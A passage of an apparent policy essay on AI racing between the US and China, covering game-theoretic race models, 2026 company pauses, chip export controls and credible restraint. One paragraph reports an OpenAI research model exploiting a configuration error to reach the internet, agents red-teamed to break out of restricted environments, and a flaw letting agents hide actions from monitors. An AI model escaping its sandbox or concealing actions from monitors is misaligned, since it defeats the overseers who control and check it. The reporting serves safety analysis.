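Limits can also drive customers to foreign models. A German manufacturer whose software stopped working on 12 June learned that Washington could cut it off overnight. Nobody can cut off an open-weight model running on the manufacturer's own computers, and the best of these models are Chinese. They are also cheaper. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A single interruption of 18 days probably drove away few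 customers, but a second or third would give them good reason to leave.

The United States would lose revenue and influence if they did, and it would no longer be able to detect some attackers. Anthropic discovered the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage because the group was working through Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no American company would have been able to notice.

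Finally, a limit may slow the armed forces' adoption of AI. Anthropic reportedly refused earlier in 2026 to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. In June, The Indian Express reported in *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why* that the company was on a government blacklist due to take effect later in the year. Some lawyers wondered whether the export-control order was part of the same dispute, though nobody has shown that it was.

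How much Anthropic's refusal harms the United States depends on what the armed forces would have done with the model and whether another company will supply one as good. If a rival's model can do the same work, the armed forces lose a few months switching to it. If Anthropic's model is clearly better at, say, finding flaws in the Pentagon's own networks, the blacklist does more harm than the refusal, because Anthropic refused two uses and the blacklist puts all the others at risk. An official who thinks autonomous weapons are essential should count the refusal as a real loss, but one who thinks current models are too unreliable to choose targets may conclude that it spared the armed forces a mistake.

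## When one side slows down alone

When a country slows its AI development without an agreement, its rival has made no commitment that it could violate. The country should assume that the rival will continue, and ask whether slowing down still leaves it safer than keeping up its own pace would have.

Slowing down gives researchers time to make a system safe before anyone builds it, but a less careful rival may then build it first. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of being first to build a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance of losing control if it does. If China is first, the chance of losing control is 30%. The overall chance of losing control is then 21% (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3). If a slowdown halves the American risk to 10% and lowers the American chance of being first to 70%, the overall risk falls to 16%. The slowdown reduces the overall risk only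 if the American chance of being first stays above 45%. If it drops to 40%, for example, the overall risk rises to 22%.

An official who fears Chinese dominance as well as accidents will want a bigger margin. If he considers a Chinese system that works as intended a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, the break-even point rises to 66%.

China's 30% may change too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a slower America might face a more careful China. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. On that evidence, a rival that has caught up may take fewer risks. But governments are not experimental subjects, and some will treat a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead.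 The Soviet Union enlarged its germ-weapons programme after Nixon gave up the American one.

### Why teams in a race cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

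A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will accept second place as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which requires

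*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, its system has a 30% chance of working. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead raises that chance to 60%. A leader can make itself safer by increasing its lead or by making the runner-up less afraid of its victory.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four cases. When *μ* is higher, skill matters more and there is less to gain from skimping on safety.

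| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, it also grows when teams have more information, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble that an uninformed team lacks.

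That result depends on teams choosing their safety once, with no chance to watch a rival and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let firms respond, and found that slower information about a rival leads firms to push a dangerous technology further. A firm gains less from a burst of speed if it knows its rival will soon notice. The United States and China will be watching each other for years, so the assumption that rivals can respond fits them better, and the older result is a poor argument for secrecy.

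### How far ahead a leader needs to be

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model by the same two economists, which describes when a leader will slow down voluntarily. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of their top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the danger then grows with the gap. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, *β* the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and *λ* the effective danger of racing.

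If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start level will not keep to a safe pace. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, endless racing by both firms is no longer stable. A leader then gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never does, because avoiding the danger is worth more to it than the ground it loses. With *g* = ½, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

Between the thresholds, whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, a leader slows until its rival catches up. The slowdown is worthwhile if both then keep to the safe pace, but if the rival goes on racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A loss that small might be worth risking to find out how the rival behaves. The firms in the model care only about profits. A government that also counts its citizens' lives has more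 to lose from a disaster, so it should be willing to slow down at a lower level of danger.

How long a leader can afford to wait depends on where its rival's progress comes from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's progress into its own research, which advances at speed *a*, and what it learns from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. If the leader stops with a gap of *G*, the follower catches up after

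*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. The follower slows as it approaches, because there is less and less left to copy. In Gan's main example, a leader who is six months ahead can stop for twelve months before losing the lead.

But the twelve months is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan derives from it that the follower must be getting about 80% of its progress from the leader. Figures from ChinaTalk suggest that China gets perhaps 20 to 30% that way. At 30%, the formula gives about seven months instead of twelve, so copying would add only about a month to the lead.

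Stopping also gives up more of the lead than any other way of slowing down. A leader stays ahead as long as its research moves at least as fast as its follower's would alone. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. On that assumption, if China alone could manage 70% of the American pace, American companies would need only about half their research computing (0.7² = 0.49) to match it, and could use the rest for safety. This estimate depends heavily on the square-root assumption; if pace rose in proportion to computing, the companies would need 70%. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that restricting companies' computing would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

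A leader that slows down alone does less harm by slowing early than by slowing late. Gan finds that a rule limiting the leader's risk in each month can make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe, yet make a catastrophe more likely overall. Such a rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, which lets a careless follower catch up when systems are most dangerous.

In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year of safety research, and 27% if both do. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other's AI. Under that assumption, a joint pause is barely safer than a pause by the leader alone. Without it, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves the chance at 79%, because the follower still completes its own system after less safety research. An official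 who wants to slow down alone therefore needs some reason to think a safe American system would protect Americans from an unsafe Chinese one.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of Δ/*e*, since a company with no lead has little room for safety precautions. But it leaves the company with no commitment to pause in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is strongest.

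In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several rival companies supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools for a slowdown. Critics suspected that regulation would mainly protect the established companies. Trump rejected international cooperation in his speech to the UN General Assembly, according to Bharath Reddy's article in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*.

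On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects it to leave the race as fast as before. In Gan's model, three companies race through the last stage of development in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint gains would stretch it to 69. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way. Spending more on safety helps less than slowing down. Even if every company had to devote a quarter of its computing to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. (The 75% is an input from the AI Futures Project,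 so the comparison between policies is more useful than the numbers.)

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that month to repair its security, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, separately reported a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting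 its safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic's pause was longer and did not follow an accident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Smaller research runs continued. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

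*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. But the country does not lose six weeks when Anthropic does, because OpenAI and Google can keep going. The delay mostly hurts Anthropic, so an American official who cares only about the lead over China has little reason to object.

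He may even have a reason to approve. If China stole a finished model, the lead from that model would vanish. Suppose that lead is seven months, and a delay of 1.4 months makes the theft less likely. If the delay cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, it saves as much of the lead, on average, as it gives up. Any reduction in the risk of an accident would be a further benefit.

There is no good evidence yet that rivals gained ground from either pause. Estimates of the American lead differ by several months, so an 11-day pause would not show up in them, and Anthropic's delay was still under way in early December. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to the Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, although a broker had also recommended the stock that day.

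The response from competitors was encouraging but vague. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a flexible ceiling on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They did not explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling. Companies may also be unable to reciprocate, because competition law could treat an agreement to slow down together as a cartel. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei wants Congress to settle the matter with a law, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would bind every American company, but it would still be unilateral restraint relative to China.

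### Slowing the rival instead

The United States has tried to keep its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. If the controls work, China has less computing power for research and the United States loses only some sales.

Export controls do not fully cut off China's access to chips. Smugglers bring chips into the country, as Scher and colleagues point out, and a rule on where companies may ship them does not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in a third country unless it also covers cloud services. An opinion essay published in April 2026 by The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, argues that the controls are losing their effect. It puts the American lead at two or three months, down from more than a year, and points out that Chinese companies compete on price and rapid adoption, which doesn't require the best models.

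Two or three months is at the bottom of the range of published estimates, and the essay does not explain the basis for the figure. More importantly, the current lead should be compared with the lead the United States would have if China could buy as many chips as it liked, so a shrinking lead does not prove that the controls failed. The essay acknowledges that the controls may have slowed the training of new Chinese models. China has far less computing power than the United States and would presumably have used more if it could get it.

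Controls on chips can also make an American slowdown safer. When America slows down, China has less to copy and depends more on its own research, which needs chips. Suppose that controls halved the speed of that research. By Gan's formula, a leader six months ahead could then stop for about 16 months instead of 12 if China gets most of its progress from America, or for about 12 months instead of seven if it gets 30%. Halving the speed would be hard, because if research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, the controls would have to remove three quarters of the computing power China uses for research.

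Opponents of the controls think the controls make an agreement harder to reach. A Chinese official who believes Washington wants to keep China permanently behind will see a proposed cap as another way to do that. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count than chips from a few known factories. The Cipher Brief's essay instead proposes copying the Cold War agreements that stabilised relations with Moscow.

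Supporters can answer that the United States can offer China chips in return for accepting a cap only because it now withholds them. This is a good argument as long as American officials are prepared to sell. If they intend to keep the controls whatever China does, Beijing gains nothing by making concessions. The offer will also lose value as Chinese chips improve, so officials who want to use the controls as leverage should do so fairly soon.

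### Convincing a sceptical rival

A slowdown does more good if the rival believes it is real. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a related but harder case. In their scenario, the United States is about to build AI that would let it destroy other governments at little risk to itself, and it promises not to destroy them. If China does not believe the promise, it may attack first, so it is in the United States' own interest to make the promise convincing.

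Partial reassurance could be enough to keep China from attacking. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States will gain the power to conquer it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use that power. The chance of conquest is then 12%. If an early war would be a tenth as bad for China as conquest, attacking would be China's better choice whenever that chance exceeds 10%. An American gesture that lowered the 40% to 30% would reduce the chance of conquest to 9% and might prevent the war.

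Most gestures are unconvincing because an aggressive government could make them too and lose little. For example, an American president could promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face by breaking his word. But an aggressive government would keep that promise only if *m* ≥ *V*, where *V* is what it would gain from domination and *m* is what it would lose by breaking the promise. If *V* is 100 and *m* is 30, it waits until it has the power and then breaks its word. Powerful AI would make this worse, because a government that used it to dominate the world would have little need for a good reputation. One president's promise is also weak evidence of what the next will do.

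Spending money in advance does little to show that a government is peaceful. An aggressive government wants to avoid an early attack at least as much as a peaceful one does, so it will spend just as much to look peaceful. A pause in training may reassure China about the next few months, but it is a weak signal of America's intentions because an aggressive America could pause too.

Patell and Guest look for measures that would change what the United States could later gain. The more practical ones include training American models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, giving Congress a say before any first strike, and ending the secretary of defence's power to withhold details of secret AI weapons programmes from most members of the committees that oversee them. None would be enough alone. Such rules might also lead a Chinese official to conclude that America expects to have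 the weapons.

The boldest idea is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country that Washington does not control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Unlike money already spent, the chips would be lost only if America broke its promise. To avoid the penalty, the United States would have to overpower the host at the same time as the main country it was attacking. But the host would gain leverage over the American economy, and Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

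Hidden systems are also a problem for every version, because China would have to believe both that the models it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. A pause has the same problem, since a rival can see that a company has stopped releasing models but not that it has stopped training them. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They could confirm a pause to the American government, but Chinese officials would have little reason to trust evaluators whom Washington had approved. To persuade them, the United States might have to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres while China admitted nobody. That would be worth considering if a false alarm in Beijing seemed more dangerous than what the inspectors might learn.
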